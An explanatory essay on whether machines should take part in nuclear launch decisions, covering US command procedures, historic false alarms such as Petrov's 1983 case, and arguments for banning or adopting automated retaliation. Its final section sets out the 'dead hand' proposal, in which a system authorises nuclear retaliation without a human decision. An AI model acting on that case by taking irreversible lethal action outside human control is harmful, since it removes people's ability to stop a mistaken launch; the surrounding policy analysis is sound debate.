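# Keeping machines out of the decision to use weapons of mass destruction

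## How nuclear launch decisions are made and where machines could enter

Many governments and experts hold that no automated system should be able to decide to use a nuclear weapon or any other weapon of mass destruction. This concern predates the current wave of artificial intelligence (AI). In *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2017), the Duke University political scientist Peter Feaver told the US Senate that engineers had been able for decades to build a command system with no human in the launch sequence, but that every generation of strategic leaders had thought the idea foolhardy. With AI, software can do more kinds of work around the decision, from reading satellite data to drafting strike options, which makes it harder to say where the decision begins.

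Weapons of mass destruction can kill very large numbers of soldiers and civilians in a single use. The four usual types are chemical, biological, radiological (weapons that spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion) and nuclear, which Fujimoto and Benz (2026) group together as CBRN in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. Most of the argument about machines concerns nuclear weapons, which nine states have or are believed to have: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

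Every nuclear-armed state needs nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the sensors, communication links, procedures and people through which it detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and transmits the order. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, list the five functions that the Pentagon assigns to NC3: monitoring the situation, planning, making decisions, directing forces (which includes sending or cancelling the order) and managing forces so that crews and weapons stay ready. American NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems, many of them decades old.

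This section follows the American procedure because so much of it is public, but not every nuclear state works the same way. According to *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025), the United States and Russia each link a vast network to a single decision-maker, while India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies.

### The warning timeline

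Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s who later wrote about command systems, reconstructed how the United States would respond to a Russian attack with intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), which take about 30 minutes to arrive. The schedule below follows his account in *Loose cannons* (Blair, 2020).

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | An infrared satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust and sends the data to warning centres |
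| 4 | Warning crews report their confidence that missiles threaten North America: none, medium or high |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and dial in whichever advisers they can reach |
| 9–10 | An officer briefs the president on the threat and the response options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight; crews confirm the attack and computers update the predicted targets |
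| 10–17 | The president deliberates and may consult advisers |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses an option and proves his or her identity with a code |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room formats and transmits the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews authenticate the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
| 22–27 | American ICBMs leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to land |
| 35–40 | American submarines begin to fire |

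These figures come from an informed outsider, and some details changed between versions. In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair 2019), the briefer is the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for US nuclear forces; a few months later Blair said it was a duty officer at the Pentagon's command centre. Estimates of how long the president has to decide vary more. Blair puts it at roughly six minutes, the number President Reagan also used, and adds in *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (2018) that the briefing beforehand may shrink to 30 seconds. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two to three minutes at best, after subtracting the time needed to confirm that the attack is real and to launch the missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risk, estimates that launching takes about two minutes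 for ICBMs and twelve for submarine missiles, which leaves at most 18 to 28 minutes for warning, briefing and decision together. These estimates count different things, so all of them can be roughly right, but none gives a president long. Officials in the Carter administration conceded, in a document that the National Security Archive (2019) published, that a president could decide to retaliate in a few minutes, but thought he "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so".

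A missile fired from a submarine offshore arrives in 10 to 15 minutes. Blair says the American process would be compressed further in that case but does not assign minutes to the steps. On the schedule for an ICBM attack, the briefing ends at minute 10 and the president authenticates a choice at minute 17, after the submarine's warheads would have landed. If launching American ICBMs takes two minutes, detection, assessment, briefing, deliberation and transmission of the order have to fit into the remaining 8 to 13 minutes. Blair concluded that such an attack could make a response before impact impossible. Cruise missiles launched from coastal waters might give no warning.

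The hurry is meant to allow launch on warning, which means launching on evidence that an attack is under way, before the incoming warheads land. Lewis calls this "launch under attack". A state can instead wait and rely on a second strike, which is nuclear retaliation after absorbing a nuclear attack. Submarines make that physically possible because they can stay hidden for months. But Blair feared that the American command network connecting them to the president would probably collapse within minutes or hours of a first strike, and military planners who shared that fear built procedures that push presidents towards firing early.

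### What is automated at each step

Warning is the most automated stage. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, describes a 2011 Strategic Command manual that divides warning into three tasks. The manual has since been released in redacted form and may have been superseded. Detection means picking out a launch against background noise such as the aurora or solar glare. Discrimination means working out whether the missile threatens anyone who matters to the United States. Notification means passing the result to command centres. Satellites and signal-processing software do much of the detection, and Saltini and colleagues describe a system that automatically classifies and escalates alerts when the data cross preset thresholds. Human operators still interpret the incoming information.

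The main protection against a false alarm is confirmation from a different kind of sensor. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) explains that under this rule, called "dual phenomenology," the assessment that goes to the president draws on two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar. On Blair's schedule, the radars report between minutes 10 and 15, after the president has joined the conference and heard the options, so the confirming evidence arrives when the president is already deliberating. Saltini and colleagues give a stricter account, in which no alert goes out until two independent systems agree, though they may mean a different level of alert.

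AI is entering this stage first. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Other possible uses are comparing a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of known missiles, and spotting a faulty sensor from odd readings. These uses are a short step from software that produces the minute-4 confidence report itself. Agahi cautions that judging whether a launch is a threat is a different problem from detecting it, and depends on a political and military context that a model may lack.

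At the decision stage, existing software already tracks the readiness of nuclear forces and presents leaders with options and their consequences, according to Saltini and colleagues. An AI system could also recommend one of those options. It could generate new ones too, re-ranking targets as intelligence changes, whereas planners have traditionally worked from fixed strike plans. While head of Strategic Command, General Anthony Cotton called AI "central" to modernising NC3 and said that human judgement would remain the final authority. The details are secret, and Saltini and colleagues acknowledge that they had to infer how far any of this has gone.

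The US president has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) sets out. Advisers can offer advice, but the defence secretary does not have to confirm the order and no one can veto it. Blair reports that in some exercises and real incidents no advisers joined the call in time, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command. A machine making this decision may therefore be replacing the judgement of a single tired person on a telephone, a point that people on several sides of the debate use to support their arguments.

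Carrying out the order mostly means following rehearsed steps. The president reads a code from a card to prove his or her identity, but the military holds the codes that unlock the weapons. Software already helps the war room compose the authenticated message, which is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the launch time, an unlock code and an authentication code. The crews compare the authentication code with one in their safe. If they match, the crews unlock the missiles and fire, and the ICBMs launch in a pre-programmed sequence. Blair and his crewmate practised until they could carry out their steps from memory within one or two minutes of receiving the order, and he later wrote that launch on warning turns people into "virtual automatons".

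This makes the last stage technically the easiest to hand over to machines. Checking one code against another needs no artificial intelligence. More advanced software might find a route for the order through a network that an enemy is jamming or destroying, which Saltini and colleagues think people couldn't do fast enough. People at this stage might notice that something is wrong, but they also make mistakes. Blair knew of an exercise in which Strategic Command retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one.

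### Degrees of human control

The phrase "AI in nuclear weapons" can mean three things. Software can inform the launch decision, for example by filtering out false missile tracks. It can make the decision, as when a program orders retaliation because its sensors register nuclear explosions on home soil. Or it can carry out the decision, for example by relaying a president's order to a submarine. Quite a few people welcome the first and third uses but reject the second.

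The standard terms for human control come from conventional weapons. The Arms Control Association, in *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), traces them to a definition that the US Defense Department adopted in 2012. Under that definition, a human is in the loop when the weapon system requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". A human on the loop can stop the system, but the system can choose and attack targets without that person's input. A fully automated system has no human in the loop.

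The terms for human control need some adapting to nuclear weapons, because a launch usually carries out a plan whose targets people chose long before. A human in the loop means that the system cannot act until a person authorises the action, and a human on the loop means that the system acts by itself unless a person stops it. An automated launch is one that a machine, once switched on, can start without a further human decision. The closest system that any state is known to have built is the Soviet Perimeter, or "Dead Hand". Having a human on the loop gives less protection here than it may in other fields. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile in flight, so a supervisor would have to understand the situation and veto the launch before ignition, within the same few minutes that already strain a president.

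Even when a human makes the launch decision, much of the process before and after it can be automated. If software has chosen which alarms to pass on and which option to list first, a president with six minutes may have little left to do except agree, especially given automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human “In the Loop”* (2024), keeping a human in the loop used to mean, in practice, that people also checked and analysed what the warning systems produced and dealt with technical faults as they arose. The association's analysts propose preserving that role by separating early warning systems from those that authorise nuclear use, so that a person has to transfer the warning output between them. Some national pledges cover only the decision itself, while others also cover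 the steps that inform and execute it.

### Always and never

A state might want a machine in this chain because of two demands that every nuclear force has to meet. The weapons must always work when the leadership orders their use, even after a devastating attack, and they must never go off by accident or without authority. Feaver calls this the always/never dilemma, and Cortino and Murphy report it as a formal requirement of the American system. If the weapons can't be relied on to work after an attack, a rival may think that a clever first strike could disarm its victim, which gives it a reason to strike early in a crisis. An accidental or unauthorized launch could start a nuclear war that no one chose.

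Measures that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons can also prevent authorized use. A coded lock on a warhead stops a thief or a rogue officer, but it also stops a loyal crew that cannot get the code. Early warning involves a smaller version of the same problem. According to the manual that Hayes analyses, operators can trade sensitivity against the number of false reports, but they can never eliminate them. For short-range missiles in a regional war, commanders deliberately accept more false reports to get faster warning. For an attack on the United States, the manual's standard is warning that is both timely and unambiguous, which Hayes considers unrealistic.

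The clearest precedent for automation is predelegation, in which human subordinates are given launch authority in advance, for use if the leadership is dead or cut off. Feaver and Geers recount in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* (2017) that President Eisenhower's 1957 instructions allowed commanders to use nuclear weapons in set circumstances when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a presidential decision. Blair says that the practice lasted through the Reagan years and that President Clinton rolled it back in about 1993. Feaver and Geers are more cautious, mentioning a reported plan to revoke at least some of it in 1976 and concluding that the public does not know whether any remains.

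Leaders predelegate launch authority for fear that an enemy could paralyse the country by killing them. Feaver and Geers explain that the officer must then hold everything needed to issue a valid order, with no lock in the way, and could therefore make an unauthorised launch look authorised to everyone further down the chain of command. The only remaining safeguard is the officer's integrity. Predelegation thus favours "always" (weapons can be used when ordered) over both "never" (they are not used without authorisation) and civilian control, a third demand that Feaver and Geers add to the pair.

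An automated launch system would replace the officer in this arrangement. It would need the same codes and the same freedom from locks, and the crews or missiles that received its order could not tell whether the attack behind it was real. It would serve "always" by removing the risk that an officer loses their nerve or disobeys, but "never" would then depend entirely on the sensors and the program. Some automation serves "never" instead. Software that discards false tracks makes a mistaken launch less likely, though it could also discard a real one.

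People draw four different conclusions from these facts. Some hold that a machine must never decide to launch, because a false alarm or a fault could then start a nuclear war without anyone having a chance to question it. Advocates of automated retaliation reply that warning times have become so short, and leaders so vulnerable, that only a response no enemy can prevent will reliably deter an attack. Other critics think that requiring a human to make the launch decision is too weak a safeguard, since machines may shape everything the person sees and leave only minutes to question it. Still others accept the principle but oppose making it a binding international rule because they doubt states could define or verify it.

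## The case for never letting a machine decide to launch

In July 2026, Nobel laureates and experts on AI and nuclear weapons met at the Vatican and adopted a declaration. *Humanity at the Threshold* (Global Nobel Laureates Assembly, 2026) states that the final decision to launch a nuclear weapon "should never be made by an ...". *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that the participants also want an international treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear operations. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, made a fuller case at the same meeting. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), he calls a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and would also keep AI out of choosing nuclear targets. The ban on automated launch is the least that prohibitionists ask for, and they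 defend it with several independent arguments.

### A mistake nobody can undo

Engineers tolerate some error in most automated systems because someone can usually repair the damage and fix the fault, but a mistaken nuclear launch would leave no chance to do either. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a brief by Chaudhry and Klein (2023) for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, extends this worry to any military decision with "major, irreversible consequences".

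American officials drew a similar line in 1980. After two false alarms that June, Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter, in a memo later quoted in Time, that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. By then, bomber crews had twice started their engines. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, their report to the Senate Armed Services Committee, Hart and Goldwater (1980) considered starting the engines prudent because it helped the bombers survive without committing anyone to an attack. On this view, a military can automate reversible steps but must keep people at the irreversible one.

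The finality of a launch is not enough to rule out machines, since a president's mistaken launch is just as final. But it does favour waiting, at least for a state that trusts its second strike, because a state that wrongly holds its fire can still retaliate with whatever survives, while one that wrongly fires has started the war it feared. Prohibitionists must also show that a person is more likely than a machine to catch the mistake in time, and false alarms bear on that question.

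### What an alarm is worth

*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, an analysis of the American warning network, treats the probability of an attack as a degree of belief that each new signal should revise. How likely an attack is after an alarm therefore depends partly on how likely it seemed beforehand.

Suppose that a warning system catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Suppose also that on an ordinary day the chance of a nuclear attack is 1 in 100,000. (All these numbers are illustrative.) Over 100,000 such days, about 274 years, there will on average be one attack, which the system will almost certainly catch, and 100 false alarms. Someone who hears the alarm should therefore put the chance of a real attack at about 1%:

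P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.00001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.0098

If a crisis raises the chance of attack to 1 in 100 per day, 10,000 such days would include 100 attacks. The system would catch 99 of them and raise about ten false alarms on the 9,900 days without an attack, so an alarm would now mean a 91% chance of attack. This probability depends on the political situation, which an infrared satellite does not measure, and it has changed even though the sensor's error rates have not.

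A second sensor helps a great deal. The table adds one that is just as accurate as the first and fails independently of it.

| What the sensors show | Chance of attack, ordinary day | Chance of attack, crisis day |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm, no second sensor available | 1% | 91% |
| Both sensors raise the alarm | 91% | 99.99% |
| One alarm, second sensor silent | 0.01% | 9% |

If one sensor doesn't detect an attack, an officer can dismiss the alarm on an ordinary day, but in a crisis the same readings mean about a 1 in 11 chance that missiles are on their way.

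A programmer could give the machine an estimate of political tension and let it do this arithmetic, but nobody has a record of nuclear attacks from which to calculate the starting probability. Whoever chose between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100 would largely decide in advance what the machine does when the alarm sounds. A crisis might also raise the false-alarm rate, for example because commanders had set their sensors to be more sensitive. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91% would fall to 50%.

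The calculation supports human judgement less than prohibitionists sometimes suggest. An officer who reasons perfectly will dismiss most false alarms in quiet times but believe most of them in a crisis, when believing them is most dangerous. Knowing the political context therefore gives much less protection during a confrontation, when safety has to come from other sensors or from waiting. The argument also applies mainly to launch on warning, since a system that fired only after detecting nuclear explosions on its own country's territory would face different and probably rarer false alarms.

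### The false alarms of 1979 to 1995

Real warning systems have raised false alarms more often than one day in 1,000. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 occasions between January 1979 and June 1980 when American command posts conferred about a detection that might indicate a threat to North America. Four of these alarms, or one every four or five months, went up a level to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. One of the four concerned real missiles, which the Soviet Union had fired in a training exercise. None reached the highest level, the conference that includes the president.

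The first of the four came on 3 October 1979. William Odom, military assistant to the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, described it to Brzezinski the same day in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (Odom, 1979). At 4 a.m. the Pentagon's command centre put Odom on a call. One of three West Coast radars had indicated "with high confidence" that a submarine had fired a missile, which would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Strictly, the duty officer should then have brought Brzezinski, Brown and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs into an emergency conference. The officer considered doing so but held back, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Odom found it "very chilling" to hear the warning staff repeat their confidence in the system while he wondered how to use the last four or five minutes. The radar had detected a spent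 rocket that was about to fall out of orbit.

Five weeks later, on 9 November, a simulated attack appeared on the live displays at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), the US-Canadian headquarters that assesses missile warnings, showing more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. According to Brown's explanation to Carter, which Odom forwarded with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979), NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was spurious, and they properly began alerting others. Within 60 seconds, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and ICBMs, noticed that their direct feeds from the sensors did not match NORAD's display. The satellites and radars were working normally and showed no attack. A threat assessment conference judged the alarm false in under six minutes.

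By then, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president on board. The archive says that software testing NORAD's computers had "inexplicably" transferred into the warning display, and not, as is often told, that someone had loaded the wrong training tape. The head of NORAD later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure. Another well-known story about that day, in which Brzezinski waits at home to tell the president of an all-out attack, is doubtful. It comes from Robert Gates's memoir, which repeats what Brzezinski told him, and Brown's account to Carter mentions no such calls.

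A single cheap computer chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent its command posts test messages in the format of a real attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip was in the equipment that assembled these messages, and when it failed, it randomly replaced some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's display showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed more. The staff telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The duty controller still sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start their engines, as the instructions required upon any indication of attack. The display cleared, then showed ICBMs, and then the Pentagon's screens filled with missiles too.

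Hart and Goldwater found that every command post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different attacks. It still took about half an hour to end the alert. One officer called a threat assessment conference largely to close the incident. Such a conference triggers its own precautions, so the Pacific commander's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no threat. On 6 June NORAD ran the same equipment again and found the fault, but the test also led bomber crews to start their engines a second time.

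The best-known case is that of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet lieutenant colonel who was on duty shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983 at a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from a new satellite system. A siren sounded and the screen showed a launch from the United States, with reliability rated "highest". Four more followed. In an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), Petrov recalled that operators watching by other means saw no missiles, but that he was under instructions to rely on the computer. He was also suspicious because the target had passed all 28 or 29 required checks so quickly. He telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. He waited 23 minutes to find out whether he was right, and later put the odds at 50-50.

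In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) worked out a probable cause of the false alarm. The satellite, the American missile fields and the sun had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight into the infrared sensor, where it looked like the glare of a rocket. They also report Petrov's most famous reason for doubting the alarm, which was that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles.

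Sources disagree on whether Petrov averted a war. The BBC says retaliation was Soviet protocol and almost certain in the climate of 1983. A Chatham House analysis makes the weaker claim that his report could have led to a preliminary command, which would have readied the system to receive a launch order from someone else. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces and one of Forden's co-authors, has said that the standard procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching.

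Podvig made that remark about the last of these incidents. On 25 January 1995 an American and Norwegian team launched a large research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia, but the notice apparently never reached the radar crews. Russia Matters' *This Week in History* (2020) compares the conflicting accounts. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that computers classified the rocket as a combat missile and that the alert went automatically to President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin said he had used the briefcase for the first time. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the Russians realised their mistake after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before they would have had to decide on a response.

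Much of this is uncertain. Podvig wrote in *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* in 2004 that Russia had never officially disclosed the details, but that the alarm seemed to have gone all the way up the chain of command. By 2020 he thought it highly unlikely that the alarm had reached Yeltsin that day, and plausible that officials had staged the briefcase scene the day after. He rated the danger at three out of ten.

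### Would a machine have launched?

Prohibitionists usually argue directly from Petrov's experience to the dangers of AI. Kallenborn (2022), in *Giving an AI control of nuclear weapons*, uses Petrov's story to support the claim that "if artificial intelligences controlled nuclear weapons, all of us could be dead". The incidents do show that computers can report an attack with great confidence when there is none. "High confidence" in October 1979 and "highest" reliability in 1983 described how well a signal matched what the designers expected of a missile. Neither rating accounted for the actual sources of the signals, which were a satellite rocket falling out of orbit in 1979 and sunlight reflected off clouds in 1983.

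It is less clear that only a person could have caught these errors. In November 1979 and June 1980 the officers compared NORAD's display with the sensors and saw that they disagreed, which a program can also do. After June 1980 NORAD added software that checked whether outgoing messages matched what had gone into the system. Strategic Air Command's duty officer, who until then had followed a rule about as mechanical as a computer's, received new instructions to compare the display with the sensors before sending crews to their bombers.

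Petrov's doubt about five missiles was different, because it concerned what an enemy would want. Someone could write it into a program, but would first have to think of it. It is also a risky rule, because an officer who dismissed small attacks on principle would miss one meant to prepare for a larger attack. According to some Russian accounts, the military worried about the 1995 rocket because a single missile exploding at high altitude could blind its radars before a larger attack.

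People were also a source of danger in these incidents. Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have passed the alarm on, so the outcome depended on who was on duty. According to the Chatham House analysis, he may have settled on one interpretation without knowing how ambiguous the evidence was. If so, he was right that time, but the same method might fail another time. Rautenbach (2022), in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control*, accepts that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in a crisis, but warns that its own limitations could raise the risk of nuclear use "subtly and without warning".

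The record of false alarms is also statistically weak evidence that people will stop the next one. If one of these alarms had led to a nuclear war, historians would probably not be comparing it with the others, so they can study only the incidents that ended well. Those would look much the same whether people are very good at stopping false alarms or have been lucky. Even without that bias, the sample is tiny. People stopped all six alarms, counting the two of June 1980 separately, which rules out only a failure rate above about 39% at the 95% confidence level. The many smaller alarms that crews dismissed every year improve the record, but most of those were easy to recognize as false.

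Political context may also have made the hard cases easier. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* attributes some of the early scepticism in November 1979 to low tension between the superpowers, though the National Security Archive describes relations as already difficult. The Stanford professor Scott Sagan, whose work the archive summarises, argues that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone worse in a serious crisis, or if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the same time. Petrov's alarm came at a tense time, which makes it the best evidence that a person can resist a false alarm under pressure, but it is a single case.

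Each alarm had a cause that the designers had failed to anticipate, and someone was free to distrust the display and act on that distrust. A machine with launch authority would have needed either the right check built in beforehand or enough general understanding to notice that something was wrong. The history supports this claim, which is narrower than the one people often draw from it. Better AI makes general understanding less far-fetched, but nobody can yet show that a given system has it.

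### No real wars to learn from

Machine-learning software needs examples to learn from, but Chaudhry and Klein point out that nuclear weapons have been used only twice, in very different circumstances from today's. Both times, the only state that had the bomb attacked one that did not, so neither case shows how to respond to a missile attack by a nuclear-armed rival.

Designers have plenty of data on what a missile launch looks like. In 1980, American satellites already compared each heat signature with those of earlier Soviet launches. But designers lack examples of someone deciding that launches are an attack and that the state should answer with nuclear weapons. Chaudhry and Klein also argued in 2023 that AI systems were too inaccurate for this work. That objection weakens as models improve, but the shortage of real wars to train on remains.

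To show through testing, with 95% confidence, that a system would launch by mistake less than once a century, engineers would have to run it for about 300 years without a mistaken launch. Simulations could stand in for some of that time, but they cover only the faults someone thought to simulate. They can also cause false alarms, as happened in November 1979 when data from a simulated attack entered NORAD's live warning system.

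No president has practised on a real nuclear war either, so lack of experience can't by itself disqualify machines. Prohibitionists have to argue that people cope better than machines with situations for which they have no examples, or at least that human failures are more familiar. Kimball makes the second argument. He says the world is already vulnerable to irrational behaviour by the handful of people who can order a launch, and should not add "computer hallucinations" to the problem. He worries that complex AI systems can behave in ways that nobody programmed, and concludes that "such unpredictability cannot be tolerated in nuclear operations".

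### Two machines reacting to each other

Chaudhry and Klein also describe what might happen if rival states both automate, which they call "artificial escalation". One side's software raises the alert level in response to something ambiguous. The other side's software detects the change, classifies it as preparation for an attack and raises its own alert level, which the first system then counts as confirmation. Each reaction may be reasonable given the data, but much of the data now comes from the other machine. Commanders who believe their rival decides at machine speed will also feel pressure to defer to their own software, which leaves less and less time for anyone to telephone the other capital.

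In 1980, journalists asked the Pentagon about a slower version of this danger, in which Soviet officers would see American forces going on alert, respond in kind and start a "chain reaction". An unnamed defence official quoted by the National Security Archive could not rule it out and said, "I hope they have as secure a system as we do". During the alarms that June, bomber crews had started their engines and a command aircraft had taken off. A Soviet program set to look for preparations for an attack might well have counted both.

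The evidence for artificial escalation consists of experiments with language models in simulated crises and the plausibility of the mechanism. No two nuclear states are known to have connected automated launch systems to each other's behaviour in this way. Requiring a person to authorise the launch would break the loop at its last step, but the machines could already have driven both sides to high alert. Kimball would therefore add "firebreaks", automatic blocks in the command system that stop any action leading towards nuclear use until a person approves it, but leave machines free to halt an escalation.

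### Someone to answer for it

Kimball also wants prohibitions that ensure "meaningful human control, accountability, and democratic oversight". He doesn't explain what accountability adds to control, and few others on this side of the debate do. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), he notes that the human-in-the-loop principle has no agreed accountability mechanisms. The Nobel assembly's declaration would hold AI developers liable when their models depart from published principles. Liability is sensible for commercial products, but it is hard to imagine as a remedy after a nuclear strike.

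A launch could kill millions of people, so someone should have to give reasons for it and bear the blame if the reasons are bad. A machine can't be blamed in any useful sense. If it launched by mistake, its designers and the commanders who had switched it on could blame each other. A critic will answer that whoever switched it on is responsible, and that no court may be left to try anyone after a nuclear war.

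That reply ignores how responsibility can affect a person before they decide. Petrov told the BBC, "I knew perfectly well that nobody would be able to correct my mistake," and this plausibly made him think harder. But the accountability he faced gave him a reason to pass the alarm up, since no one would have criticised him for doing so. Because he doubted the computer, he was investigated, by people he believed were looking for a scapegoat, and then reprimanded for mistakes in the logbook. Keeping a person answerable helps only if the institution lets that person say no.

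### Banning what nobody intends to do

No government says that it wants a machine to decide, so a sceptic can accept the arguments above and still find a ban pointless. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, an essay first published in The Atlantic and carried by Reader Supported News, concedes that nobody is inviting AI to join a meeting of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It warns that an arms race could still move AI up the chain of command over the years, without anyone having chosen that result at the start.

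Greene (2023), in *AI Nuclear Weapons Catastrophe Can Be Avoided*, answers the sceptic most directly. The United States promised in 2022 to keep a human in the loop, but Greene argues that such a promise may not last if circumstances change. American planners feel no need for automated nuclear weapons partly because they don't see rivals building them. Greene imagines a world in 2050 in which Russia and China have automated parts of their arsenals, the Pentagon has dropped its promise in response, and North Korea, afraid of losing its leader, has fielded missiles that may fire when their sensors register the shock of an attack. To prevent this, he wants the five permanent members of the UN Security Council to lead negotiations on a ban covering research, development and deployment.

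Greene also observes that states avoid firm commitments to keep machines out of launch decisions because they don't want to give up a possible advantage or fall behind if an enemy automates first. This undercuts the claim that nobody intends to automate, since a government with no interest in the option would lose nothing by renouncing it. The Soviet Perimeter system shows that at least one state came close to automating launch, and some strategists now openly recommend automated retaliation.

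Kimball calls national policies and executive orders "inadequate" because they are easy to change. He points out that the final text of an American-led declaration on military AI dropped the draft's commitment to human control of nuclear weapons. UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 urges nuclear-armed states to affirm such control, but does not bind them. States can leave treaties as well, and the fear of falling behind that would lead them to break a promise in Greene's scenario could also lead them to break a treaty. A treaty would mainly make it harder to change course, since withdrawal is normally public and gives rivals some notice, whereas a government can abandon its own policy quietly.

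## The case for automating nuclear retaliation

A few strategists argue that a machine certain to retaliate would make nuclear war less likely, for two reasons. First, it would assure retaliation even if an enemy killed the country's leaders, so the enemy would gain little by killing them. Second, it would commit the country to retaliating, and a threat that would be suicidal to carry out is easier to believe when no human has to carry it out. The two reasons require different machines, and it is easy to use the reason for one machine to justify the other.

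### Retaliation after the leaders are dead

An enemy that cannot destroy all of a country's nuclear weapons might still hope to prevent retaliation by killing the few people who can order it, or by cutting them off from their forces. Strategists call this decapitation. Suppose an attacker believes such a strike has a 30% chance of preventing any reply. Those odds are terrible in peacetime, but in a crisis, when the attacker already thinks war is likely, they may look better than waiting to be struck. A system that retaliates whether or not the leaders survive brings the chance of preventing a reply close to zero.

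Automation could also make the defender more patient. A president who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less need to launch on warning and can wait to see whether the warheads are real. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, the best-known advocates of an American system, write in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (2024) that the Soviet Union's Perimeter system gave its leaders a chance to ride out a first strike without losing the ability to retaliate.

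Probably the best argument for automation is that a machine at the end of the process would give people more time to question a false alarm at the start, which prohibitionists also want. This works only if the machine waits for proof of an attack, such as nuclear explosions on its own country's soil. A machine that fired on satellite and radar data would have to act within the same few minutes as a president, so it would give people no extra time.

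### What Lowther and McGiffin would automate

Lowther, a deterrence researcher, and McGiffin, a retired colonel, first made their proposal in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), an article for the online magazine War on the Rocks. They start from what they call attack-time compression. Soviet bombers in the 1950s needed hours to reach their targets, missiles cut that to minutes, and newer weapons could cut it further. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, who thinks a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. They also worry that an enemy might use low-flying cruise missiles, which can evade radar, to knock out parts of the command system before the main attack.

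They considered three alternatives to automation. The United States could build forces that can absorb a surprise attack, for example by moving missiles around on roads and railways. It could adopt a policy of striking first when intelligence shows that an attack is coming. Or it could station missiles close to its rivals, so that they too have only minutes to react, and hope that fear makes them negotiate. In 2019 they recommended automation cautiously. They wrote that the country "may need" such a system, that artificial intelligence was "no panacea", and that their main concern was for Washington to do something about shrinking decision time. Five years later, after China's nuclear build-up and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, they had concluded that America needed a dead hand more than ever.

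The 2024 article also describes the machine more precisely. Soon after an election, the president would meet with advisers, review the first strikes an adversary might attempt and choose a response to each. The system storing these choices would have two modes. In manual mode, software processes the warning data faster than today's system and shows the president the pre-selected response that best fits the attack, but the president still decides. In automatic mode, the system detects incoming weapons, finds the closest match among the president's choices and authorises the response itself. The president could switch to automatic mode during a crisis and tell the adversary so.

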